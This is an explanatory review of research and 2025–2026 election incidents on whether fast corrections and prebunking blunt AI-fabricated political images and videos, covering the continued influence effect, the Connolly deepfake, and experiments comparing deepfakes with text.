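# Do Fast Corrections or Prebunking Blunt AI-Fabricated Political Images and Videos?

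## What corrections and prebunking try to do

AI-fabricated political images and videos are made or altered with AI to show political people or events in ways that did not happen. People usually call an item a deepfake when it shows someone doing or saying something they never did or said, and the word also covers audio clips. One example is the fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, which Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, count among the images that fooled millions of people online. Similar deception is possible without AI. An editor can slow down real footage or put a false caption under it to make what researchers call a cheapfake. But with AI image generators, almost anyone can now make a convincing scene in seconds without technical skill.

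Newsrooms, election offices and platforms can debunk a fake after people have seen it or prebunk it beforehand. Debunking corrects a specific falsehood, as when a newspaper reports the morning after a fake photograph shows a candidate in handcuffs that the candidate was giving a speech in another city at the time. Prebunking informs or warns people before they see a falsehood, as when an election office announces that fake arrest photographs will probably circulate in the last days of the campaign. Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, is a more demanding form of prebunking that pairs a warning about a manipulation technique with a weakened example of it. The same office might show voters a clearly marked fake of an invented candidate in handcuffs and explain how forgers use shocking scenes and dates close to the vote to rush people into ignoring their doubts.

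Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Some treat prebunking and inoculation as synonyms, while others, according to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026), also count simple warnings and labels as prebunking. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024) found prebunking and debunking so hard to separate in real life that they reviewed them together in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*. A fact check published while a fake is still spreading debunks it for people who have already seen it and prebunks it for those who have not.

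### The continued influence effect

False information, such as a fake picture, often keeps affecting people's judgements after a correction, even when they accept the correction. This is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) named it in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, using a story about a warehouse fire that psychologists still use to study the effect.

In an early version of the experiment, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a booklet of thirteen short messages about the fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. For most readers, the fifth message reported that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Some read on the next page that this was wrong and the closet had been empty, while others did not learn this until the twelfth message. A control group read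 from the start that the closet was empty. After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions such as why the fire had been so intense, or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A coder who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the answers that pointed to careless storage. The control group averaged 1.3, the group with the late correction 3.5, and the group with the immediate correction 4.0, though more than 90 per cent of the students in both correction groups remembered the correction.

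The effect is probably smaller than in these early results. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers, who spread points over possible answers according to how plausible they found them. Those who had read the falsehood and its correction gave the false explanation 21.7 points out of a possible 60, against 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the original. An earlier pair of web experiments found no difference, but the control group there read a denial that itself mentioned paint and gas cylinders, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

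People may keep using a detail they know to be wrong because the correction leaves a gap in their account of the event. In the fire story, the paint explains the smoke and the explosions. Without it nothing does, and people seem to prefer a complete account with an error to a correct one with a gap. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this by giving some readers a replacement cause, telling them that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. These readers drew 2.60 inferences from the paint and cylinders, against 4.14 for readers who saw only the denial and 4.32 for readers who saw no correction, so the denial alone had almost no effect. The replacement did not work completely, since readers who received it still mentioned the paint and cylinders about as often as everyone else who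 had heard of them. In a companion experiment, the same goods were in a shop across the street, where they could not have caused the fire. Readers remembered them well but hardly used them, so a false detail seems to keep influencing readers only if it helps explain the event.

The rival explanation is that people store both the false item and its correction but retrieve only the false item, because it comes to mind easily and recalling the correction takes effort. *The psychology of misinformation*, an explainer from First Draft, a non-profit that worked on online falsehoods, gives the example of someone who reads that a video of a drunken politician was manipulated and later remembers only that the politician was drunk. According to *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024), recalling the correction also brings the falsehood to mind, but people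 can recall the falsehood without the correction.

The newest test points more towards incomplete revision of readers' mental account of an event than towards a retrieval problem. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read a news report in which a journalist or a blogger accused a company of causing a waterworks to shut down, and a journalist or a blogger then withdrew the accusation. The researchers tested readers' understanding of the event after each statement. The more of the accusation remained in readers' understanding after the retraction, the more they agreed with it at the end. The credibility of the two sources mattered only for readers who knew who was speaking before they read each statement. It made no difference for readers who found out afterwards, though still well before the final questions. If retrieval were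 the whole problem, credibility should have mattered for them too. The two explanations can both be true, however, and Hey and colleagues found some effects that incomplete revision does not explain by itself.

Each explanation suggests a remedy. If corrections fail because they leave a gap in the story, the fact-checker should say where the candidate really was that evening as well as that the photograph is fake. If they fail because people don't recall them alongside the false claim, the correction should be closely tied to that claim. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) reports that readers relied less on a false claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, which is evidence against the old worry that repeating a falsehood to refute it makes matters worse. All of this evidence comes from written stories, and a picture of an arrest may not explain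 anything its viewer was wondering about. If the same holds for images, a fake picture should linger most where it seems to explain something, such as a candidate's sudden absence, or confirms an old suspicion.

Warning people in advance helps, within limits. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010), 125 students read about a minibus accident in which an early message said the passengers were elderly. Students who read no retraction drew on the passengers' supposed age an average of 5.06 times. A retraction alone lowered this to 4.04, a drop that could be due to chance with 25 students in each group. Adding a general warning that news reports are not always double-checked lowered it to 3.36, which was not reliably better than the retraction alone. Adding a specific warning, which explained the continued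 influence effect with two examples, lowered it to 2.12. That worked about as well as a retraction that named the real passengers, a college hockey team (2.22). In a second experiment, students who got both the specific warning and the hockey team explanation averaged 1.04, but 17 of the 42 still used the falsehood at least once. Ecker and colleagues think warnings most likely work by making people check where a remembered detail came from before relying on it.

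*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) also reports a weak result for a general warning, in two experiments with 1,223 people that used a one-sided economics article written by ChatGPT. Reading a passage beforehand on why AI text can be biased or false lowered people's trust in AI text in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the article afterwards did, though only the two measures together removed the influence entirely. The result may not carry over from text to pictures, but it suggests caution about prebunking studies that measure only how wary people say they have become.

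### Two meanings of "fast"

Faster correction can mean shortening either of two delays, and researchers call both correction latency. The viewer's delay is the time between a person seeing the fake and seeing the correction. The post's delay is the time between the fake's first appearance and its first correction, during which the post keeps spreading.

The time between a post and its correction can easily differ from the time between a person seeing the post and learning of the correction. Suppose someone posts a fake arrest photograph at 9 a.m. and a correction appears beneath it at 9 p.m. A woman who opens the app at 9:05 p.m. sees both at once, even though the correction came twelve hours after the post. Most of the people who saw the picture during the day will never learn of the correction. If a fact-checker instead publishes within ten minutes, a man who saw the photograph in its first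 moments but hears about the fact check from his daughter on Sunday has still had days to repeat the story.

How much a correction can do depends largely on how soon it appears. If a post's views arrive at a rate that halves every *h* hours, the share of views still to come when a correction appears after *L* hours is 2^(−*L*/*h*). With an illustrative half-life of four hours, a correction after four hours can accompany half of the post's total views, one after twelve hours an eighth, and one after a full day less than 2 per cent. Even a persuasive correction cannot help people who see the post only once, before the correction appears. In practice corrections will do less than these shares suggest, because, as *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) notes, fact checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to falsehoods.

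The case for speed is less clear for the delay between a viewer seeing a falsehood and seeing its correction, which is a question of memory. In the 1992 warehouse experiment, cutting that delay to a single page did not make the correction work better, and the average results leaned toward the longer delay. With only about twenty students per group and a longest delay of a few minutes, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit from speed. Studies comparing warnings before a falsehood with corrections after it disagree about which works better, and Spearing and colleagues judge the two roughly equal overall.

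The two delays interact. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, and the first few exposures increase belief the most, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. A post that circulates uncorrected for a day reaches more people and reaches some of them several times.

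### Three outcomes

A correction or a prebunk can change whether people believe the picture is real, what they think of the politician shown, and how far the post spreads. Researchers measure belief by asking people whether the picture is real, and opinion by asking them to rate the politician. They measure spread by counting views and reposts or, in a laboratory, by asking people whether they would share the post, which shows only what people say they would do.

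Correcting a false belief does not always repair the opinions it shaped. Nyhan and colleagues reviewed six interventions against specific false claims about American elections. Five improved accuracy on at least one measure, mostly for the claim being corrected. In one study, people stopped believing a particular story of fraud but trusted elections no more than before. Corrections have had mixed effects on opinions of individuals. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he*, ran three experiments in which people read an accusation against a fictional man, John, and then its retraction. The accusation continued to lower people's opinion of John in one experiment, but they discounted it fully in the other two. The paper also describes an earlier study by the political scientist Emily Thorson, in which a report falsely accused invented candidates of taking money from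 a convicted felon. The accusation still hurt opinions of the candidates after it was corrected, but only among people from the opposing party. Mickelberg and colleagues suspect that an accusation sticks when it fits what people already believe, which is discouraging because most political attacks are designed to do so. Fabricated confession videos have even swayed viewers who knew the videos were fake.

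Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that falsehoods change beliefs far more than they change attitudes. Their evidence is mostly about health, but if the same holds for politicians, a fake may fool many people while hardly changing their opinion of its target. A study that found no harm to the politician's ratings after a correction would then show little about the correction, because the fake may have done little harm to begin with.

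People share things they know to be false because they find them entertaining, expect social rewards, or want to hurt the other side. Convincing every viewer that the handcuffs are fake might therefore not reduce reposts. A platform that quietly stops recommending the picture could reduce its audience without changing the mind of anyone who had already seen it.

A warning that leads people to reject more fake photographs may also lead them to reject more real ones. Geissler and colleagues therefore had participants judge both genuine and fabricated images, and asked separately which ones they would share. They wanted to measure discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, rather than a general increase in doubt. The more people distrust all pictures, the more convincingly a politician caught on camera in a real scandal can call the footage fake. Researchers call this benefit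 the liar's dividend.

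## AI fabrications in recent campaigns and how they were corrected

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what delays the correction of fakes. In Ireland, in California and on X a week before the US midterm elections, people passed off AI-made scenes as real events. In Texas, campaigners put a real candidate into scenes so odd that many viewers probably realised AI had made them, which made a correction much less useful.

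### Catherine Connolly's fake withdrawal

On the evening of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video made to look like the nine o'clock news from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, a fake version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announces that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, has left the race. A fake Connolly confirms this "with great regret" while someone in a fake crowd calls out "No, Catherine". A fake political correspondent then says that Friday's election is cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, will become president. Sources differ on when the video appeared. According to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, it was circulating while Connolly took part in the last television debate, but Culloty (2025), in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election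 disinformation*, writes that it appeared late that night, after the debate.

Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at EDMO Ireland, a research group that monitors online disinformation, told RTÉ that the video was far better than any other deepfake of the campaign. The studio set and graphics were right, and the fake presenters pronounced the names properly. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, found it so convincing that he searched news sites for the story before checking the account it came from.

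Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office caught the video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The commission then asked for an urgent review through channels it had agreed with the platforms beforehand. Yet The Irish Times (2025) reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours, and that Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. If O'Leary and The Irish Times are both right, nearly all of the delay fell between the commission's warning and the removal. However, RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* dates Meta's removal of the page to Tuesday.

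Reports also differ on the fake bulletin's reach. The Irish Times gives almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, while The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gives more than 160,000 views. The news aggregator Briefly, summarising the Irish Independent, attributes the 160,000 to a series of fake bulletins over several days, which probably explains the difference. No one has published hourly figures, so we can't tell how many views a faster removal would have prevented.

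Copies of the video stayed online after the original was removed. A YouTube channel with the same group's videos was still up on Wednesday morning, and YouTube closed it later that day. The video also remained on X, which said it would label the posts as manipulated media. In the same week, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-made attack on his opponent Zohran Mamdani and, according to a spokesperson, deleted it after five minutes. By then people had saved it and were sharing it widely.

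Connolly corrected the falsehood herself on Wednesday. "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland," she said, and she asked people to report the video and not to share it. This correction was unusually easy to make because it gave people a complete replacement for the false story, as the petrol-soaked rags explanation did in the warehouse experiments, and anyone could confirm it by watching her continue campaigning. But the people who needed the correction had to come across it in the news. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) recorded no corrective information on Meta's platforms, YouTube or LinkedIn in the run-up to the vote.

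The audit also suggests that the response to the Connolly video was better than usual. During the campaign EDMO Ireland reported 26 AI-made election items to platforms that had promised a rapid review, and the platforms acted on 13. YouTube acted on eight of nine, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok removed five of ten. LinkedIn acted on neither of its two items. Meta acted on none of its five, though it answered reports of all kinds in about eight hours on average, often with a refusal. Meta probably treated the Connolly video differently because an official body and a national newspaper were both asking about it.

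Nobody knows how the video affected voters. Some commenters seemed to believe it and others called it fake. Connolly had led Humphreys by 38 per cent to 20 in a poll published the week before, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, records that she won. The commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, questioned the same 1,312 people three times around the election, but its summary of the results, *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), has no finding about the video. The second round of questions ran from 17 to 23 October, so researchers could in principle compare answers from before and after the video appeared. They would probably find little, because few people in a sample that size are likely to have seen it.

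### Two pictures made with Google's AI

On Friday 5 June 2026, while Donald Trump was amplifying unfounded claims that California's primary election was rigged, users of X, Facebook and Threads posted a picture of a blue-haired person holding folded papers in front of a ballot box. One X post said the scene was in Glendale, California. Another asked whether people still doubted that the state was using people to "ballot harvest", or collect and hand in other voters' ballots. On Monday 8 June, *Image of a blue-haired person does not show 'California voter' committing fraud* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false. It is unknown how many people saw the picture or whether any platform labelled or removed it.

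People shared the picture as a photograph even though it had the visible logo of Gemini, Google's AI tool, in the bottom right corner and warped, misspelt lettering on the ballot box. Gemini also detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools build into the images they make.

On 26 October 2026, eight days before the midterms, an X user posted a picture of Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein together at a "Maui sunset", with the caption "But...but...Trump!" Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified it as AI-made the next day. It is unknown how many people saw the picture or whether X took any action, and the picture may have appeared in an earlier post.

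Lead Stories, a fact-checking website, took about three hours to check the post, according to time stamps on the web pages it saved as it worked. It saved the post at 15:16 Universal Time on 27 October, the page of Google's SynthID detector at 15:30, and searches for matching news reports just after 18:00. Most of the delay came before the fact-checkers started, so noticing the post sooner would have helped more than faster detection tools, which would have saved little time.

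The detector's result was not conclusive, because a SynthID mark means only that someone made or edited an image with Google's AI. A genuine photograph brightened with the same tool could also carry one. Both sets of fact-checkers therefore looked for news reports of the scene as well, and found none. Readers cannot safely rely on chatbots either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers about fakes from several of them, both before and after it had published its own checks.

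### The Talarico advertisements

In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit, posted six AI-made advertisements over several days mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In another he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign saying that God is nonbinary. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, reported on 22 June that the singing advertisement had millions of views. It is not known how many people saw the other five or whether the platforms responded.

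On 9 June, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted an AI-made image that appeared to show Talarico as a woman. Later, Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an advertisement in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that deepfakes mislead people and that he had tried to ban them through legislation. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," he said (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

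It was correct to say that the scenes never happened, but few people probably thought that a Senate candidate had really sung that song in that dress. The advertisement makes a claim about his politics, and someone who knows the footage is fake can still accept that claim. To answer it, Talarico or a fact-checker would have to explain what he has said and done on the subject. That takes longer than running an image through a detector, invites argument, and keeps attention on the topic his opponents chose. The problem is worse with some AI clips that show Talarico reading out posts from X. According to PolitiFact, the clips are fake but use real posts, so a correction that deals only with the clip leaves the posts unanswered. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an advertisement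 as AI-made may still be influenced by its false content.

Corrections therefore work differently on deceptive and openly synthetic images. A deceptive image depends on viewers taking it for a record of a real event, so showing that it is fake removes its main support. An openly synthetic image works more like a cartoon or an insult, and most viewers already know it is fake, so a correction adds little for them. The Connolly video and the two pictures were deceptive, while the singing advertisement was openly synthetic to most, though perhaps not all, of its audience.

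Whether an AI image is labeled does not determine whether people take it as real. The Connolly video came from an account with "AI" in its name and the ballot-box picture had a Gemini logo on it, yet people still believed them or shared them as real. Labels can also be lost when someone downloads a clip and posts it elsewhere because, as O'Brien and Culloty point out, YouTube's notice of synthetic content is not part of the video file. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes two videos from the Texas primaries. A parody channel portrayed Trump as a baby, under a YouTube label, while Senator John Cornyn posted a more sophisticated AI video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" without any disclosure. Hardly anyone would mistake either for news footage, with or without a label.

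### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Openly synthetic attacks may now be a large part of the problem, because campaigns have started paying to promote them. According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

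The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 advertisements using AI by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million in spending. By 11 October, the project had counted 220 videos and $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. More than 70 per cent of the 220 did not disclose their use of AI.

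These figures include any advertisement made at least partly with AI, even if AI only replaced stock footage of, for example, a handshake, so they are not counts of deepfakes. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* explains that the team also misses many cases because federal law and many states require no label. It catches the obvious deepfakes but overlooks subtler uses. The team also searches for advertisements that carry an AI disclaimer, which makes disclosed advertisements easier to find, so the true share without disclosure is probably above 70 per cent.

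A correction that arrived after several days would be nearly useless against the ballot-box picture, but it could still reach much of a paid advertisement's audience if someone paid to show it to them, because a campaign can keep buying views for an advertisement for weeks.

### Full Fact's audit of harm

Fact-checkers cannot give every fake the same attention. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reported that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, and raised the question of how much of it does any damage. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, an audit Full Fact carried out with the University of Westminster, answers that question in detail.

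The auditors examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that had circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026, with tens of millions of views in total. The items included videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, so the set is broader than political pictures. The auditors judged 94 items (84 per cent) substantially misleading, meaning that they left people with a substantially false understanding rather than being wrong only in some narrow detail. They also assessed whether each item could cause or contribute to a specific harm, using a model from an earlier four-year research project. The model covers eight kinds of harm, including violent unrest, financial scams, damage to health, and shifts in political attitudes. The auditors found substantial potential for harm in 46 items (41 per cent) and little or none in the other 66 (59 per cent).

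At least 48 items were therefore seriously misleading but unlikely to do any specific harm, so not every false item needs an emergency response. When the auditors did see possible harm, it was most often to a large part of society or all of it (39 of the possible outcomes) and seldom to one person or group. They also concluded that the misleading items give the public more reason to distrust information generally, even when they do no specific harm.

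Full Fact says the percentages describe this collection, not all AI fakery. The harm ratings are judgements about what could happen. The auditors did not measure whether anyone was hurt, changed their mind or stayed at home on election day.

### Why incidents cannot show whether a correction worked

None of the four incidents has a comparison case that would show what the fabrication or the correction did. Measuring the effect of Connolly's denial would require an identical election in which she said nothing, and measuring the effect of the video would require one in which nobody made it. Her victory doesn't answer either question, because she was already far ahead. RTÉ recalls that in Slovakia in September 2023, fake audio of the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing election rigging circulated just before a vote that he lost. People feared that the clips had made him lose, but his defeat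 doesn't show that they did, just as Connolly's win doesn't show that the video was harmless.

Collecting more incidents would not solve this. Fact-checkers tend to pick items that are already spreading, so the fakes they correct will usually have had larger audiences than the ones they ignore. Simply comparing the two groups could therefore make it look as if corrections helped fakes to spread. Comparing views before and after a correction makes corrections look more effective than they are, since most posts fade anyway. Comments are also unreliable evidence, because the people who write them are not representative of a video's viewers.

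Researchers can create the comparison that real campaigns lack. They can show the same fake to two randomly chosen groups, correct it for only one, and ask both what they believe and what they think of the politician. Any difference larger than chance would produce is then due to the correction. These experiments are less realistic than a campaign, because the participants know they are in a study and nobody else in their lives is talking about the picture.

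## Whether fabricated pictures persuade more than false text

Many disinformation researchers expect a fabricated video to do more harm than the same lie in writing. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated how threatening AI-made text, images, audio and video were in politics, health and other fields. Political deepfake video got the highest average rating, 6.31 out of 7, though the estimates for political video and audio overlapped. In health, the experts thought text was the bigger threat.

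Most experiments that compare the same falsehood in different formats have found little difference, but they used cruder fakes than anyone can make today.

### Why pictures might be special

People may treat pictures as evidence. Viewers of a video seem to see the event for themselves instead of having to trust a writer's account. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) call this the realism heuristic, meaning that people trust video more because it looks more like the real world. Pictures are also vivid, so they may stir stronger feelings. They are easy to take in, too, and people tend to believe a message more when they process it easily.

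Memory may add to the effect. According to *Face/Off*, a paper on deepfaked film remakes, people infer where a remembered scene came from rather than replaying the past like a recording. Someone who remembers the face and voice from a fake interview may later think they came from a real broadcast.

If people treat pictures as evidence, more of them should believe a scandal they watch than one they read about. If pictures persuade because they are vivid, a video should provoke stronger emotions than text. If they persuade because they make a claim easier to take in, even a still picture beside an article should make the article more believable. And if pictures confuse memory, more viewers than readers should claim to remember an event that never happened.

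### An invented scandal in four formats

The largest of these experiments found no advantage for video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, then tested them in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative American sample. The sample numbered 5,724, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from WashU, Lucas's university.

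Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the 2020 Democratic primary candidates. For some, the feed also contained an invented scandal about one candidate, Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written item or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw a campaign attack advertisement or no extra item. The video deceived 42 per cent of its viewers, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. The video reduced people's liking for Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advertisement did.

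A large minority believed the scandal, but seeing it on video did not make people more likely to believe it. Lucas thinks party loyalty explains more, since people doubt a scandal that makes their own side look bad, whatever the evidence.

A second experiment with the same people suggests that a fake's content strongly affects whether people spot it. Participants looked through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Only 21 per cent correctly identified a short clip in which a fake Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent spotted one in which a fake Donald Trump announces his resignation. The gap between these two videos was 68 points, compared with two points between formats in the first experiment, though the tasks were different. A dull fake video seems to fool far more people than a sensational one. This limits the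 damage, because the scenes that would hurt a politician most are also the hardest to believe.

Party loyalty also affected how people judged real footage. Half of the Republicans, but only 20 per cent of the Democrats, believed a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after an election.

### Still pictures and real footage

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text with AI-made still images and with real video taken out of context, a kind of cheapfake. In December 2023 they showed 982 American adults mocked-up news articles on two subjects. Some articles made a false claim about a missile strike on flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014, and others announced an invented peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

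Format made no difference to how credible people found the MH370 story. For the Ukraine story, people found the real video more credible than the text and were more willing to engage with it. The AI-made stills rarely did better than text for either story. Hameleers and van der Meer report that emotional reactions did not differ by format for either story.

These results count against two of the four ideas. If ease of processing gave pictures a general advantage, the stills should have raised belief in the articles, and they rarely did. If vividness gave them one, the video should have stirred more feeling than the text, and it didn't. The idea that pictures work as evidence still holds in a narrower form. People have seen a lot of real footage of Putin and Zelenskyy, so a real clip presented with a false story is plausible, and this kind of deception doesn't require AI.

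*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 people in ten countries and found that deepfakes heighten emotions. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio's summary of the study, they do so more than ordinary video or text, but do not always deceive people. Deepfakes may therefore provoke stronger emotions without making anyone more likely to believe what they show.

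Other comparisons with text have had similar results. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024) reports one experiment with cheapfakes and one with deepfakes, and participants found neither kind of video more believable than the same falsehood in writing. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, in which participants found edited videos no more credible than false text or a false image alone. Hameleers worked on all three papers, so their results are not fully independent.

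### Homemade deepfakes of Irish politicians

The best evidence that pictures confuse memory comes from Ireland, but a larger study did not confirm it. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with tools he found online. He produced damaging but plausible stories about two leading Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The researchers showed each of 443 people one fake story between two true ones and asked whether they remembered the event.

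*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of participants who had only read about the event falsely remembered it, compared with 14 per cent for the audio and video versions and 25 per cent for a better video that the student made with a paid service. The memory explanation predicts this pattern. But if the four versions reached equal numbers of people, each percentage is based on about 110 participants, and 6 per cent is only about seven people.

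A larger study by the same university, University College Cork, found almost no difference. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* (2024) reports that more than 2,000 people saw a fake story in which Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin said something damaging about housing. About 23 per cent of those who watched the deepfake claimed to remember the story, compared with 22 per cent of those who read it. The larger study deserves more weight, though the two studies also used different stories. A politician's careless remark about housing may be so easy to imagine that a video adds nothing.

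The effects on voting intentions were just as uneven. Hedrih reports that in the smaller study, the paid-service video of Harris made people 23 per cent less willing to vote for him and the audio version 31 per cent less willing, while Murphy and colleagues' abstract gives the largest effect of the deepfakes as 20 per cent. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The Journal reports that in the larger study, the deepfakes lowered voting intention by 4 per cent and the written versions by 13 per cent. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text, and the larger study's results do not contradict this.

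### How the comparison and the outcome change the answer

Researchers can reach alarming or reassuring conclusions from the same data, depending on what they compare the fake with. In Barari and colleagues' study, a deepfake harmed Warren compared with showing people no scandal, but not significantly more than a written version did. A campaign deciding whether to answer a fake needs the comparison with no scandal, while a fact-checker deciding whether pictures need a special kind of correction needs the comparison with text.

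Many studies do not compare fabricated images or videos with false text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, lists no comparison condition for some well-known experiments. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), published in June by a team at Utah Valley University, compared deepfakes with genuine political videos. According to the press release *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content*, the two changed people's opinions at similar rates, and only 15 to 19 per cent of participants identified the deepfakes. So a deepfake can influence people about as much as a genuine political video, but a written version might have done just as well.

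The outcome researchers measure matters as much. In spring 2023, Weikmann and colleagues showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview about Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption. The others saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, above one of three clips: the same real interview, a version with her words from another interview spliced in, or a deepfake. For the deepfake, a voice imitator spoke the false claim and the app Reface matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

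Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, about one point below the real interview on a seven-point scale. Yet they agreed more strongly than viewers of the real interview that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47), and they rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The spliced clip also raised the false belief (4.25) but did not significantly hurt her ratings. The real clip with the false caption was more credible than the deepfake but had no significant effect on the false belief or her ratings.

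The deepfake therefore ranked last on credibility but did the most harm to opinions of the politician, so an experiment that measured only one of these would have missed the other. The study had no text-only group, but the group shown a false caption above a real clip comes close, since the lie was only in writing. Hearing von der Leyen say the words seems to have affected people who did not trust the video. This fits an experiment by Viorela Dan in which faked scandal videos damaged a politician and text did not.

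This result warrants caution. Weikmann and colleagues asked about four false beliefs, and only one changed. That belief was the closest to the clip's content, so some participants may have been recalling the video rather than stating a belief. The researchers placed the question among others near the end of the survey to reduce this problem, but could not rule it out.

### What better generators do to older results

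None of these experiments used the video generators of 2026. The Warren deepfake dates from 2020, and the von der Leyen clips and the MH370 and Ukraine articles date from 2023. The Irish fakes probably date from 2024 or earlier. Reface changed only von der Leyen's lips, whereas the seven current generators in *DF26* (2026), including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, produce whole scenes. They made 2,420 of the 2,691 public-speaking videos in that test set.

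Older results probably combine two opposite effects. A video may gain credibility from looking like evidence and lose it through noticeable flaws, such as a voice that sounds wrong or lips that lag behind the words. Text has less room for such flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. If the two effects roughly cancelled out in 2020, removing the flaws should leave video with an advantage.

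Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) provide some support for this in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They took images that people had made with the generator Midjourney and posted on Reddit by mid-2025, and wrote a false news headline to match each one. The 212 American participants saw 20 of these pairs, mixed with 20 real photographs with true headlines. They rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, then how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10.

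People believed a false headline more when its picture looked real to them and seemed to prove the point. Each extra point of perceived realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of perceived proof with 0.29. Surprise made no difference. These are correlations, since the researchers did not attach realistic and unrealistic versions of a picture to the same headline. The study also had no group that saw the headlines alone, so it can't show whether pictures persuade more than text.

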